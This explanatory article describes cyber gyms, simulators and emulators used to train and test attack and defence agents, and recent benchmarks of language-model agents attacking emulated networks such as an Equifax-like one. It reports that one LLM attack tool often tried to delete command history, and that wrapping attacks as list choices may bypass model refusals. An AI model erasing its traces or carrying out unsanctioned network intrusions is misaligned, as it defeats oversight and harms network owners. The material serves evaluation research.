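# Simulation and emulation in cyber defense gyms used to test language-model agents

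## What cyber gyms, simulators and emulators are

A cyber gym is a software environment in which an agent repeatedly observes a computer network, picks an action and receives a result and a reward. Researchers use gyms to train and compare programs that attack or defend networks on their own. In most gyms, the network exists only as data. An action such as "exploit this host" is one entry in a fixed list, and a few rules decide whether it works. Some gyms can also carry out the same actions on virtual machines, which are complete computers running as software on another computer. Researchers began using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in gyms later than other agents. These models can choose from the list like any other agent, but they can also type commands at a machine's command line and read the output.

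### The gym loop on a small office network

The name "gym" comes from OpenAI Gym, a toolkit that gave a common format to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains the format in a joint report with the Alan Turing Institute, using a game called cart-pole, in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced on its end. The agent sends "left" or "right". The gym computes the result and returns a reward, along with the new position and velocity of the cart and pole. After each run, called an episode, a reset returns everything to the start. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its moves, usually a trained neural network.

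The same loop works for an office network. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes a much-used scenario with a segment of user machines, a segment of enterprise servers, and a third segment with one critical operational server and three more user machines. Suppose an attacker already controls the receptionist's PC. The attacker is the red agent, which might scan a segment, exploit a service on another machine or raise its own privileges. The defender is the blue agent, which can inspect a machine, kill suspicious processes or restore the machine to a clean state. Green agents stand in for the staff. In TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, they do local work or contact servers, and occasionally one triggers a false alert or lets the attacker in by falling for a phishing email.

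In one step, the gym might report an odd connection from the receptionist's PC to a server, and the blue agent might choose "restore". The gym then applies its rules for that action, works out what the red and green agents did in the meantime, and returns a new observation and a reward. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives typical rewards of −2 when the attacker compromises a machine, −1 for restoring one, and +0.1 for leaving things alone. A blue agent that restores a machine at every alert therefore loses reward each time, even when the alert is a false alarm.

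Neither side sees the whole office. The red agent has to scan before it knows which machines and services exist, and the blue agent sees alerts, some of them false, without seeing the red agent itself. This is partial observability. Formally, Hicks and colleagues define such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, $(S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma)$. Here $S$ is the set of true states of the network, $A$ the action space (every action the agent can choose from), $P$ the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and $R$ the possible rewards. $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $O$ gives the chance of each observation. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

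$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1},$$

the sum of its future rewards $r$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

### Why reinforcement learning needed fast simulators

An agent that learns by trial and error makes many mistakes, so training it on a working network is risky. Virtual machines are safer but slow. In *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, Schwartz (2019) reports that his simulator, running on a laptop, performed roughly 17,000 to 126,000 actions a second, depending on the size of the network. Between two virtual machines, scanning a single port took a quarter of a second, and one exploit took roughly three to five seconds, timed with a stopwatch. Even at its slowest, the simulator was more than four thousand times as fast as the scan.

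Training an agent takes much longer on virtual machines than in a simulator. CSET timed code from a competition winner, whose agent updated its neural network once every 20,000 steps. The simulator took an average of 3.15 milliseconds a step, so simulating enough steps for one update took about a minute. At four seconds a step, virtual machines would take about 22 hours.

Schwartz wrote NASim, the Network Attack Simulator, for an honours degree at the University of Queensland. The agent plays a penetration tester, someone who breaks into a network with the owner's permission to find its weak points. It decides which scan or exploit to use against which machine, and in what order. Schwartz left out lower-level details to keep the simulator simple and fast, and wrote that agents would need testing in more faithful simulators before any commercial use. The first official package, Schwartz's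 *Network Attack Simulator* (2020), came out in July 2020.

CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, supports both attackers and defenders. Baillie, Standen and colleagues (2020) presented it as a work in progress in *CybORG*. Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021), at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, described a fuller version in a second paper also titled *CybORG*. They wanted to train an agent quickly in a simulator and then test the same agent on virtual machines.

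Microsoft released CyberBattleSim in April 2021. The agent plays an attacker who already controls one machine in a company network and tries to spread to others, against a simple built-in defender that detects and wipes infected machines with preset probabilities. The simulation runs no machine code, so no exploit takes place. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) presents this partly as a safety feature, because an attacker trained there can't be used directly against a real network.

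The CAGE Challenges are public competitions for automated defenders, built on CybORG. The Technical Cooperation Programme (TTCP) organises them, and *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) lists its members as the UK, the USA, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Entrants build the blue (defending) side, which faces a red (attacking) side that the organisers supply. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two challenges used a small enterprise network and the third used a network of drones. The fourth, which TTCP released in February 2024, has five blue agents defending the networks around a fictional military base.

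### Simulation, emulation and the reality gap

In a simulation, the network exists only as data, rules compute the effect of each action, and no real commands run. Standen and colleagues define a simulation as a finite state machine, which is a record of every system's current condition plus rules for how each action changes that record. In an emulation, virtual machines or containers (lighter, isolated environments that share the host's operating system kernel) run real operating systems and services, and real commands run on them. *Automated Cyber Defence*, a 2023 review of the field by Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, makes much the same distinction.

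When the red agent attacks the office file server in a simulator, a rule checks whether the server is reachable and vulnerable, perhaps draws a random number, and, if the attack succeeds, changes the server's entry to "compromised". In an emulator, a program sends packets to a running file-sharing service, which may let the attacker in, refuse the connection or crash.

To tell whether a paper means a simulator or an emulator, it is safer to check whether an operating system is running than to rely on the word "fidelity". TTCP calls CybORG a "high-fidelity cyber simulation", but *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) rates CybORG's simulation as low-fidelity and only its emulation on virtual machines as high-fidelity.

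Some gyms have an emulation mode, which keeps the simulator's list of actions but carries out each one on emulated machines. CybORG does this by also defining every action as a command. The mode is meant to check for the reality gap, the difference between how a simulated environment and the real system behave, which is a well-known problem in robotics. Standen and colleagues worry that a simulation may leave out information an agent needs to succeed.

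Hicks and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists in November 2025, divide the gap in two. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, with its users and attackers, and the real one. The modelling gap comes from the interface, which covers what the agent observes, which actions it has, how its steps line up with continuous network activity, and how the reward reflects the real goal. An agent trained on a live network with real users and attackers would face no virtualisation gap, but it would still face the modelling gap, because somebody has to turn the open-ended work of running a network into a list of choices. Network defenders work through command lines and graphical tools, and Hicks and colleagues point out that neither directly provides the kind of action that reinforcement learning requires.

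### Language models with shell access

A language-model agent with shell access can use a command line directly, writing its own commands and reading their raw output. The shell is the program that runs commands typed on a computer.

A developer gives the model a written task, such as finding out whether the office file server has a known weakness. The model replies with text containing a command, such as a call to Nmap, a widely used tool that lists the services a machine offers. An ordinary program extracts the command, runs it, adds the output to the session text and sends it all back to the model, which writes another command. This repeats until the model marks the task finished or reaches a limit on steps or cost. Designs vary in how they divide the work. For example, HackSynth, a penetration-testing agent that *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) cites, pairs a planner with a summarizer.

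A language model with shell access follows the same basic loop as a gym policy, but its inputs and outputs are different. A typical gym policy receives a row of numbers and returns the number of an entry in a list of actions, all of which are valid even if some are poor choices. The model receives tool output that may run to pages, and it can return any string of characters, including a mistyped option that produces only an error message.

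A language model can play the gym's version through a wrapper, which is code that sits between the agent and the gym. The wrapper turns the observation into text and the model's reply into an action from the list. If the model writes something like "exploit host 3", the gym carries out that action.

### Two separate questions

Papers on this subject often conflate whether the machines are modelled or real with whether the agent picks actions from a fixed list or writes its own commands. "Real" machines here include virtual machines and containers that run real software.

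| | Agent picks from a fixed list | Agent writes its own commands |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines modelled as data** | The CAGE Challenges, in CybORG's simulator | Sparsely populated |
| **Machines real** | NASim's emulation mode | A language model with shell access on a cyber range (an emulated network for exercises or tests) |

The top right cell has few entries because a simulator that answers any command an agent might type would have to work out what the real program would have printed. A simulator that could do this reliably would be close to a working operating system.

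The bottom left cell causes most of the confusion. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) describes NASim's emulation mode, in which containers or virtual machines replace the modelled hosts, live services reproduce the vulnerabilities, and Metasploit, a large library of ready-made exploits, executes the attacks. The machines and exploits are real, but the agent still only picks an entry from NASim's list. Its success is evidence that its choices work against real software, but not that it could have written the commands.

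For years this hardly mattered because the agents could not write commands, and choosing from a short list of actions was a sensible way for such small models to act on a network. By CSET's count, the agent that won the second CAGE Challenge had 20,938 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) across all its networks, at a time when the largest AI models were approaching a trillion. The challenge offered 158 defensive actions across thirteen computers, and the winner considered only 36 of those actions.

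Researchers now test general language models in the same gyms. *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (2026) compares attack programs written by a language model with a conventional reinforcement-learning agent on NASim scenarios. *No One Architecture Fits All* describes simulation gyms as the standard place to test autonomous cyber agents, and cites earlier work in which teams made up entirely of language models performed much worse than trained policies in CAGE Challenge 4.

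It is hard to infer from such a result how well the models could attack or defend a real network. A trained policy has had thousands of episodes to learn how one simulator behaves, while a language model brings general knowledge of tools and commands that it has little chance to use when choosing actions from a list. A high score would be hard to interpret too, because the gym supplies every command that the model would otherwise have to get right. Saika and colleagues note that language-model agents may complete several steps of an attack and then refuse to continue because of their safety training. A model that refuses to write a working exploit may well be willing to pick "exploit host 3" from a list, in which case testing it in the gym would not reveal the refusal.

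## What a single action does inside a simulator

In a simulator, an action such as "exploit this host" only checks and updates stored data. The designer specifies in advance everything that decides the outcome: the action's preconditions, success probability and effects. Preconditions are the facts that must hold for the action to work, such as "the attacker can reach this machine" and "this machine runs a web server". The success probability is the chance that the action works when they do. The effects are the changes to the stored network, such as changing the attacker's access to the machine from "none" to "user".

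Standen and colleagues define CybORG's simulated actions by their preconditions and effects, and the other gyms follow much the same pattern. In symbols, if the network is in state $s$ and the agent picks action $a$, the next state is

$$s' = \begin{cases} \text{eff}_a(s) & \text{with probability } p_a, \text{ if } s \text{ meets the preconditions of } a \\ s & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\text{eff}_a$ applies the action's effects and $p_a$ is its success probability.

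### An exploit in NASim, field by field

The *Actions* reference page for the simulator NASim lists the fields that make up an exploit. The example values below are for ssh_exploit, an exploit in NASim's *Understanding Scenarios*. SSH is a standard service for logging in to a machine remotely.

| Field | Meaning | Value for ssh_exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Address of the machine, as a subnet number and a host number | The agent's choice, such as (3, 2) |
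| Service | The software that the exploit attacks | SSH |
| Operating system | The system it works on (if blank, any system) | Windows |
| Probability | Chance of success once the preconditions hold | 0.6 |
| Cost | Points that the action costs the agent | 2 |
| Access gained | The attacker's access to the target after a success | User |
| Required access | Access the attacker needs on a captured machine that can reach the target | User (the default) |

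The example network has three subnets, or segments. One is a DMZ, a buffer zone facing the internet, with a single Linux server. The other two sit behind it, one with a single sensitive server and the other with three user machines. The agent starts on the internet, and its goal is root access, meaning full control, on the sensitive server and on one of the user machines. Each is worth 1,000 points.

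The server in the DMZ runs a web service, and the firewall lets web traffic in. The agent has an exploit for web services that works on any operating system and always succeeds. Using it deducts 3 points and changes the server's record from no access to user access in one step. A second action attacks Tomcat, a program running on the same server. This action deducts 1 point and always gives root access. The ssh_exploit would always fail here because the server runs Linux.

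NASim has three flags for failed actions. A connection error means the agent could not reach the target, a permission error means it lacked the required access, and an undefined error covers other cases, such as an exploit that failed at random. These flags take the place of all the error messages, timeouts and crashes that real tools produce.

The scenario's author chooses these costs and probabilities, and an agent will learn to take advantage of small differences between them. If attempts are independent, an exploit with cost $c$ and success probability $p$ has an average cost of $c/p$ per success. The ssh_exploit then averages about 3.3 points per success, slightly more than the web exploit's 3 points, even though a single SSH attempt has a lower cost. On a Windows machine that runs both services, a well-trained agent would therefore prefer the web exploit, mostly because of the values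 in the scenario file rather than anything about SSH itself.

### CyberBattleSim's three attacker actions

In CyberBattleSim, the attacker can run a local exploit, run a remote exploit or connect with a stolen credential. A local exploit runs on a machine the attacker already controls. Microsoft's examples include reading a password or token from the system's cache and gaining administrator rights. A remote exploit starts from a captured machine and targets another one, for example a SharePoint site that exposes someone's SSH login.

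Each vulnerability has a precondition, written as a logical formula over the machine's labels, and a fixed outcome. The outcome may be control of the machine, a leaked credential or the name of another machine on the network. To use a credential, the agent selects it along with a source machine, a target machine and a port. The credential is only a label, and the connection works if the label matches.

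Unlike NASim, CyberBattleSim makes credentials part of the planning problem, but it also leaves a lot out. Standen and colleagues call its design flexible but note that the agent's observations lack information on the second-order effects of its actions.

### CybORG's red and blue actions

CybORG stores more about each machine than NASim does. Its host files include process numbers, user accounts, passwords, password hashes and installed patches. The stored state also changes when an action creates a file or opens a network connection. Standen and colleagues wanted this detail to reduce the chance that an action would succeed in the simulator but fail on a real system.

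The first test scenario gave the red agent eight actions. It could sweep the network for machines, scan ports, guess SSH passwords, exploit a known flaw in Windows file sharing, read a machine's network settings, upgrade to a more capable remote session, set up a route through a captured machine, or wait. Password guessing worked because both target machines had weak logins in their records, one of which was the username "pi" with the password "raspberry".

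The CAGE Challenges use broader actions. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) uses the second challenge, where the red agent can discover machines, discover their services, exploit a service, escalate its privileges and finally carry out "Impact" against the operational server. Each action creates a condition that the next one requires. For instance, an agent must discover a service before exploiting it.

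CAGE Challenge 4 keeps this chain and adds to it. The red side can choose between a fast, noisy scan and a slower, quieter one. It can also check whether a service is a decoy and degrade the services that green agents use. The blue agents can analyse a machine, remove malicious processes, restore the machine, set up decoys, and block or reopen traffic between zones of the network.

Remove deletes the red agent's user-level sessions from the stored state, but it does not work once the red agent has gained full privileges. Restore resets the machine's record to its clean starting values, whatever the red agent did there. Those values include the original weaknesses, so the red agent can take over the machine again in the same way. Resetting the record is trivial for the simulator, so only the penalty on Restore discourages constant use.

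### Counting the action space

A gym builds its list of actions by pairing every kind of action with every target. A small NASim example has three hosts, one exploit and three scans, which gives 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 actions.

*NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) extends NASim and adds an emulator, but the list of actions stays short even when they run against real software. There are 10 actions per host. Five are exploits: one each for the ProFTPD file server, the ElasticSearch search engine, and the web applications Drupal, PhpWiki and WordPress. One is a privilege escalation through a flaw in the Linux kernel, and four are scans for services, operating systems, processes and other machines. A network with eight target hosts therefore has 81 actions, including one to stop.

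Many of the 81 actions can never work. Of the five exploits, the WordPress and ElasticSearch ones work only on Windows machines and the other three only on Linux. The privilege escalation doesn't work on Windows either.

Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026), in *NASimJax*, a much faster reworking of NASim, give a general formula:

$$|A| = N_h \times \big(|A_{\text{scan}}| + |OS| \times (|V_{\text{svc}}| + |V_{\text{proc}}|)\big)$$

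Here $N_h$ is the number of hosts, $|A_{\text{scan}}|$ the number of scans, $|OS|$ the number of operating systems, and $|V_{\text{svc}}|$ and $|V_{\text{proc}}|$ the numbers of vulnerable services and processes. The paper's largest test networks have 40 hosts, four scans, two operating systems, three services and three processes, so the agent has 40 × (4 + 2 × 6) = 640 actions. That is a lot for reinforcement learning, but the whole list would still fit on a few pages.

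A shell accepts too many possible inputs to list. The basic ASCII set has 95 printable characters, which gives about $3.6 \times 10^{39}$ 20-character strings, and a command can be much longer than that. Almost all of these strings produce an error. Of those that do something useful, many do the same thing, because most jobs can be done with several tools and each tool's options can be written in several ways.

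A gym can also tolerate mistakes that a shell would not. In one NASim input format, the agent gives the action type, subnet, host, service and other parameters as separate numbers. If the host number is too large for the subnet, NASim wraps it around to an existing machine. If the numbers describe an exploit that is not in the scenario, the agent does nothing for that step and receives no penalty. At a command line, an attack sent to the wrong address reaches whatever machine has that address, or none.

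### Why simulated failures reward retrying

If a simulator gives an exploit a fixed probability of success and stores nothing about failed attempts, a second attempt has the same odds as the first. Real exploits sometimes fail at random, but they also fail because someone patched the machine, in which case the next attempt will fail too.

Suppose an attacker has to capture five machines in a row, has an exploit that works with probability 0.8, and may try up to three times on each machine. If the attempts are independent, a machine survives only when all three fail, which has a probability of $0.2^3 = 0.008$. The chance of capturing all five is

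$$(1 - 0.2^3)^5 = 0.992^5 \approx 0.96.$$

Now suppose instead that each machine has a 20% chance of being permanently immune, and that the exploit always works on the rest. The first attempt on a machine still succeeds 80% of the time. The second and third attempts are worthless, because only immune machines survive the first. The chance of capturing all five is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

Reality is probably in between. If 10% of machines are immune and the exploit works eight times in nine on the others, the first attempt again succeeds 80% of the time.

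| | First attempt succeeds | Second succeeds, after one failure | Third succeeds, after two failures | All five machines captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 80% | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Some of both | 80% | 44% | 9% | 59% |
| Permanent immunity | 80% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

All three rows have the same first column, so someone who measured how often an exploit works the first time and entered 0.8 in the scenario file could not tell which row the simulator should follow. A simulator that uses independent draws would follow the top row, which is the most favorable to the attacker.

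This affects what an agent learns as well as its score. When attempts are independent, another try is worthwhile whenever the probability of success times the target's value exceeds the points deducted for trying, and this is as true after ten failures as at the start. If a target is worth 1,000 points and each exploit attempt deducts 2, an agent trying to maximize points would have no reason to give up. The main constraint on retrying is the step limit, a cap on actions per episode that NASim's *Creating Custom Scenarios* describes. An agent trained this way has little reason to learn to look for a different way in after a couple of failures, as a human tester would.

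Some evidence points the other way. When Janisch and colleagues ran a trained agent on virtual machines, some actions failed because of unreliable connections, and some exploits failed for no obvious reason, but the agent could recover by repeating the action. A failed action leaves the observation unchanged, and the agent's network gives the same action probabilities for the same observation, so the agent usually picks the same action again without any deliberate strategy for retrying.

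So independent failures do occur on real software. But the virtual machines came from Metasploitable, a collection of deliberately vulnerable systems, so the test probably didn't include a patched service. On an immune machine, the same habit could have used up the rest of the agent's 20 steps.

### What the rules assume away

Routing is one of the things Janisch and colleagues say their simulator leaves out. An attacker on the internet usually cannot reach an internal machine directly and has to pass traffic through machines it has already captured. The simulator allows an action as soon as a path to the target exists, without requiring the agent to set up the route. They show that their emulator can set up the route automatically, so the simplification may be fair for an agent that only has to choose targets. In the first CybORG test scenario, by contrast, routing was one of the eight actions,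 and the agent had to learn when to use it.

NASimEmu also assumes that an exploit works if the matching service is running. Janisch and colleagues point out that a real service may have a patch or an unusual configuration. Scenarios in the original NASim typically leave out services for which the tester has no exploit, to keep the problem small. The agent can therefore attack nearly every service it discovers, whereas a real tester spends much of their time finding out which of the many services on a network have a weakness.

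Firewalls in NASimEmu either block all traffic between two subnets or allow all of it. The original NASim models firewalls more realistically. A scenario can allow some services and block others, and individual machines can have their own firewalls. In the example network above, the server in the DMZ blocks SSH connections from two of the three user machines. Schwartz added host firewalls in September 2020, in the same release as privilege escalation.

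NASimEmu cannot store or use passwords that the agent finds, so it cannot represent an attacker who breaks into one machine and then logs in to the next with a password found there. Janisch and colleagues suggest adding this ability, borrowing the idea from CyberBattleSim.

NASimEmu has another acknowledged limitation that affects the failure calculations. In its added scenarios, it sets up each machine at random, independently of its neighbours, whereas machines in a real office tend to resemble each other. If all five machines in the chain came from the same template, so that either all were immune or none were, the attacker would capture all five 80% of the time, compared with 33% when immunity is independent. The same exploit with the same first-attempt success rate can therefore give 33%, 80% or 96%, depending on assumptions that may not appear in the scenario file.

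### Adding realism without leaving the simulator

*E-NASim*, by Koo, Moon and colleagues, uses explicit conditions instead of a random number to decide whether an attack works. It takes its actions from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used, and gives each one a "pre-state" that must hold beforehand and a "post-state" that follows.

For example, an attack on Windows file sharing requires that the target has a particular vulnerability and that the attacker has already discovered a credential. If both are true, the simulator marks the target as compromised and gives the attacker user access. For remote attacks, the simulator checks conditions on both the attacking machine and the target. If a condition is missing, the attack has no effect and will keep failing until something else in the network changes, whereas retrying could eventually succeed if each attempt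 were an independent random draw.

Koo and colleagues trained an agent on two networks. On the smaller one, with two subnets, the agent settled at about 17 steps per episode after roughly 1,000 episodes. On the larger one, with six subnets and 40 attack techniques, it settled at about 10 steps after roughly 4,000 episodes. There it learned to run a scan, find and exploit a flaw in Log4j (a widely used Java logging library), then move to another machine through Windows file sharing, and finally take over a Tomcat web server.

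These results show that an agent can still learn when every attack has strict conditions, but not that the learned attacks work better than those from NASim. Koo and colleagues say they were not trying to demonstrate superior performance, and they did not run the attacks on real machines. Experts wrote all the conditions by hand. If an expert forgets a condition, the simulator allows the attack even when that condition is not met, just as NASim would. Such omissions are hard to check for. For example, the paper's summary of the learned attack includes the file-sharing exploit, which needs a discovered credential, but lists no step in which the agent discovers one.

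Tholl and colleagues argue that CybORG lacks actions that human defenders take routinely, so they added three defender actions to CAGE Challenge 2. Patch makes a machine harder to exploit, Isolate disconnects it from the network, and Unisolate reconnects it. They also removed the decoy actions, which they considered less useful for an automated defender, and Monitor, which runs after every step anyway.

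Isolate disconnects a machine from the network. Attacks to or from the machine fail while it is disconnected, and the blue agent loses 0.2 points for the disruption if it is a user machine, 0.4 if it is an enterprise server and 0.5 if it is an operational server. Any session the red agent already has on the machine survives, and the red agent can use it again once the machine is reconnected, unless the blue agent has cleaned the machine.

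Patch protects a machine only temporarily. Each machine has a patch score between 0 and 1, which starts at 0 and is the probability that the red agent's exploit or privilege escalation will fail. Each use of Patch adds 0.3 to the score, and each such attack subtracts 0.35. After a single patch, the red agent's next attempt therefore fails 30% of the time, and the attempt after that is certain to succeed. Three patches in a row raise the score to 0.9. If the blue agent then does nothing more, the next three attempts fail with probabilities of 0.9, 0.55 and 0.2, so the red agent has about a 90% chance of succeeding within three tries and always succeeds on the fourth.

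A real patch doesn't wear off because someone attacks it. Tholl and colleagues say the decline is meant to represent the attacker's reconnaissance and to stop the blue agent from relying too heavily on Patch. Both aims are reasonable for a game, but the decline rewards retrying even more than independent draws do, because each failure improves the attacker's odds.

The main test was whether an agent could still learn with the new actions. Tholl and colleagues first compared two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, over many settings. The best PPO setting reached an average reward of −48.5 and the best DQN setting −107.7, where closer to zero is better, though they note that runs of 150 episodes may have been too short for some agents to finish learning. They then trained a tuned PPO agent in the original and extended environments, and it learned roughly equally good policies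 in both. This shows that the added complexity didn't make training fail, as it easily could have, but not that the policy would defend a real network any better.

### The pull towards speed

Each extra fact that an action can change makes a simulator slower or harder to build, and some recent work has kept the number of such facts small. Simon and colleagues rebuilt NASim as NASimJax, using JAX, a software library that compiles numerical programs to run on graphics processors. During an episode, only three things about a host can change: whether the attacker can reach it, whether the attacker has discovered it, and what access the attacker has. Everything else stays fixed, so the simulator can apply an action with a few operations on ones and zeros and run thousands of networks in parallel. Adding a patch score or a store of stolen passwords would give the simulator more to update.

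With 4,096 networks running in parallel, training on a small scenario in NASimJax ran at 4 million steps a second, compared with about 51,500 for NASim, which Simon and colleagues describe as a speed-up of up to 80 times. With eight networks in parallel, the speed-up was about 13 times. At the top speeds, a billion steps would take about four minutes in NASimJax and more than five hours in NASim, although larger networks would run more slowly in both.

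In their simulator, Simon and colleagues deliberately leave out the details of individual vulnerabilities, exploit timing, detection, defender responses, how attackers keep their access, and data theft. During training, they also block any exploit that does not match the target's operating system and software, so the agent cannot waste a step on a mismatch. The agent only has to find a path through a network, and they say the simulator is not meant for questions about how exploits work.

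Even that problem was hard. After a billion training steps on randomly generated 40-host networks, PPO solved about 15% of the test networks and PQN, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, solved about 37%. Simon and colleagues consider neither learned policy meaningful. The choice of training networks mattered a lot. With both 26 and 40 hosts, agents trained on networks with few connected subnets did best in later tests, even on networks with more connections than any they had trained on. Training on densely connected 40-host networks went worse, but an agent with memory still reached about 72% when the training method kept returning to networks where the agent had the most left to learn.

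Experiments of this size would be impractical in a slower simulator, and they can show a lot about how agents learn to plan. Simon and colleagues leave open whether any of these policies would work on emulated machines.

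## What the same action requires on a real machine

NASimJax can rule out exploits that don't fit the target, but on a real machine, finding out which exploits fit is a large part of the job. To "exploit host 3", an agent with shell access has to learn what the host is running, find a weakness in it, get a tool to exploit that weakness, work out whether the attempt succeeded, and keep any access it gained.

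### What "exploit host" involves at a command line

Researchers have built a test network based on the 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. According to *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), the original attackers broke into two web servers through a flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications in Java. The flaw had been public for two months. On one server they found login details in plain text, which they used to enter the database servers and copy data out of 48 databases. In a simulator such as NASim, breaking into one of those web servers would be a single action.

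At a command line, the attacker first has to identify the service and its version. In NASim, a scan returns a label such as "SSH", and the matching exploit requires that label. A real scan returns open ports and a guess at the software behind each one, which may not be the software with the flaw. In excerpts Anthropic published from attacks on the rebuilt Equifax network, the scan identified Tomcat, a server program, but the flaw was in a Struts application running on it. The attacker had to recognise that application from other clues.

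The agent must next choose a tool and configure it. A known flaw may have several published exploits, and each needs details such as the target's address, the location of the vulnerable page and what to run after getting in. If one of these details is wrong, the exploit often does nothing, just as it would against a patched machine.

Much of a real machine's output is ambiguous. In NASim, the agent can at least see from the failure flags whether it lacked a connection or lacked permission. When a real command prints nothing, the exploit may have failed, a firewall may have dropped the reply, or the command may have run and had nothing to print. In one of Anthropic's excerpts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 looked for files on its own computer, got an empty result, concluded that it was in a "highly restricted environment" and stopped without ever scanning the target network.

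The attacker also has to notice when an approach cannot work. An agent can spend its whole time limit adjusting an exploit for a flaw that the machine does not have. According to Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), Claude Opus 4 had become much better at changing its approach when one wasn't working.

When an exploit works in CybORG, the attacker gets a session, an entry in the stored data that lasts until some action removes it. On a real machine, the attacker may only have run one command. To keep control, attackers usually use that command to install a small program that connects back to a server they run, called a command-and-control server, and waits for instructions.

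An attacker may be unable to connect directly to the next target. The attacker's computer could not reach the Equifax databases, so it had to send every database command through a captured web server and bring the stolen data back out through one too. An agent in NASimEmu doesn't have to set up this routing, but an agent with only a shell does.

Finally, the attacker has to remember what it has gained. The Equifax network has 48 sets of database logins, and each is useful only with the right address. A gym keeps track of such facts itself, but on a real machine a basic language-model agent has only the text of its session so far. A login it needs may appear a long way before the current command, with the output of unrelated scans in between.

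### Incalmo and MHBench

Singer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, tested whether language models could do this work across a whole network. They built MHBench, a benchmark of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each and no defender. They designed ten by hand, using public reports of real attacks and common network layouts, and generated the other 30 with a program. The program creates two to four subnets with 7 to 15 machines each and turns 30% of the machines on the internal subnets into targets. It then creates a path to each target where every step depends on a known vulnerability or a misconfiguration, such as a plaintext password. The attacker has to steal files in ten of the networks and gain root access to key machines in the other 30.

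Singer and colleagues first ran existing attack systems on ten of the networks. One was PentestGPT, where a language model suggests commands and a person types them in. Another was Caldera, an attack tool from the non-profit research organisation MITRE that uses no language model. The most successful was ExpertPromptShell, an ordinary loop of commands and outputs with a prompt that the researchers wrote with an expert at a leading AI company, and it did best with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers could not test OpenAI's reasoning models or GPT-5 because a safeguard in OpenAI's public interface stopped those models from carrying out attacks.

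Singer and colleagues built an alternative, Incalmo, in which the language model plans with five tasks instead of writing shell commands: scan a network, move to another machine, raise privileges, search a machine for information, and copy data out. The model writes its plan as short Python functions, so it can, for example, loop over every known network and scan each one.

Ordinary programs without a language model then carry out the tasks. When the model selects a move to another machine, the program for that task looks for a vulnerable path to it, picks a matching exploit from Incalmo's own library or from Metasploit, and runs it. If the exploit works, the program installs software to keep control of the new machine. These tasks are broader than many gym actions. A NASim agent has to choose which service to exploit, while Incalmo's planner can specify just a starting machine and a target.

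Incalmo also keeps a database of the machines, services and logins found so far, which the model can query instead of searching through old output. An attack-graph service uses this database to suggest possible routes to a target. A command-and-control server runs commands on captured machines.

With Sonnet 4 in both systems, ExpertPromptShell succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks and Incalmo on 37. Each system had five attempts per network, of up to 75 minutes each, and succeeded if it captured at least one critical asset (a file or machine) in any attempt. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, and ExpertPromptShell on none. Over the five attempts combined, Incalmo captured at least half of the critical assets on 21 networks and all of them on nine, while ExpertPromptShell never captured more than 24% on any network. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost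 at most $15 in model fees.

In a run on the Equifax network, Sonnet 4 used Incalmo to break into a web server that was a dead end. It then captured the other web server, found database logins there, and began taking data from the databases one after another. Incalmo can take the data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes.

### How the shell-based systems failed

To see where ExpertPromptShell went wrong, Singer and colleagues wrote a reference solution for each of the ten networks and broke it into tasks, such as finding the right vulnerability or gaining access to a server. They then searched the logs for output showing which tasks the model had completed. ExpertPromptShell completed between 1% and 30% of the tasks, depending on the network and the model.

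Even on the two networks where the model had done best, a manual review of the logs showed that between 47% and 90% of what it tried was irrelevant, such as guessing SSH passwords, looking for misconfigured files and attacking services that had no exploitable flaw. When it did attempt a relevant task, it used the wrong commands in 6% to 41% of cases. In one run, Sonnet 4 wrote a long and complicated exploit for the Struts flaw, but got it wrong.

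The other systems did no better. CAI, an open-source attack system, used nine commands to find the external web servers, tried three unrelated exploits and stopped. PentestGPT never ran more than six commands. After finding a web server, it advised looking for vulnerabilities without suggesting how, and it often tried to delete the command history on the attacker's own computer.

Based on these numbers, bad choices seem to have hurt the models' performance more than bad commands did. That complicates the idea that the models knew what to do and only lacked the skill to do it. But the interface also affects how many bad choices are available, since a shell allows far more ways to waste time than a list of five tasks does.

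When ExpertPromptShell got into a machine, it often failed to keep a stable connection. Sonnet 4 tended to rerun the exploit for every command it executed on the captured machine. This becomes harder with each extra machine in the chain, because every command has to pass through all the earlier exploits. Sonnet 4 also used SSH and reverse shells (connections that the captured machine opens back to the attacker). These were good enough for a network with four chained layers, but common firewall settings blocked them elsewhere.

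The session text also grew too long. In one run, 108 commands produced a context of 54,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and one command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues think such long contexts make it hard for a model to keep track of its plan. Long contexts cannot explain every failure, though, because PentestGPT stopped long before its context filled.

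### Where Incalmo's advantage came from

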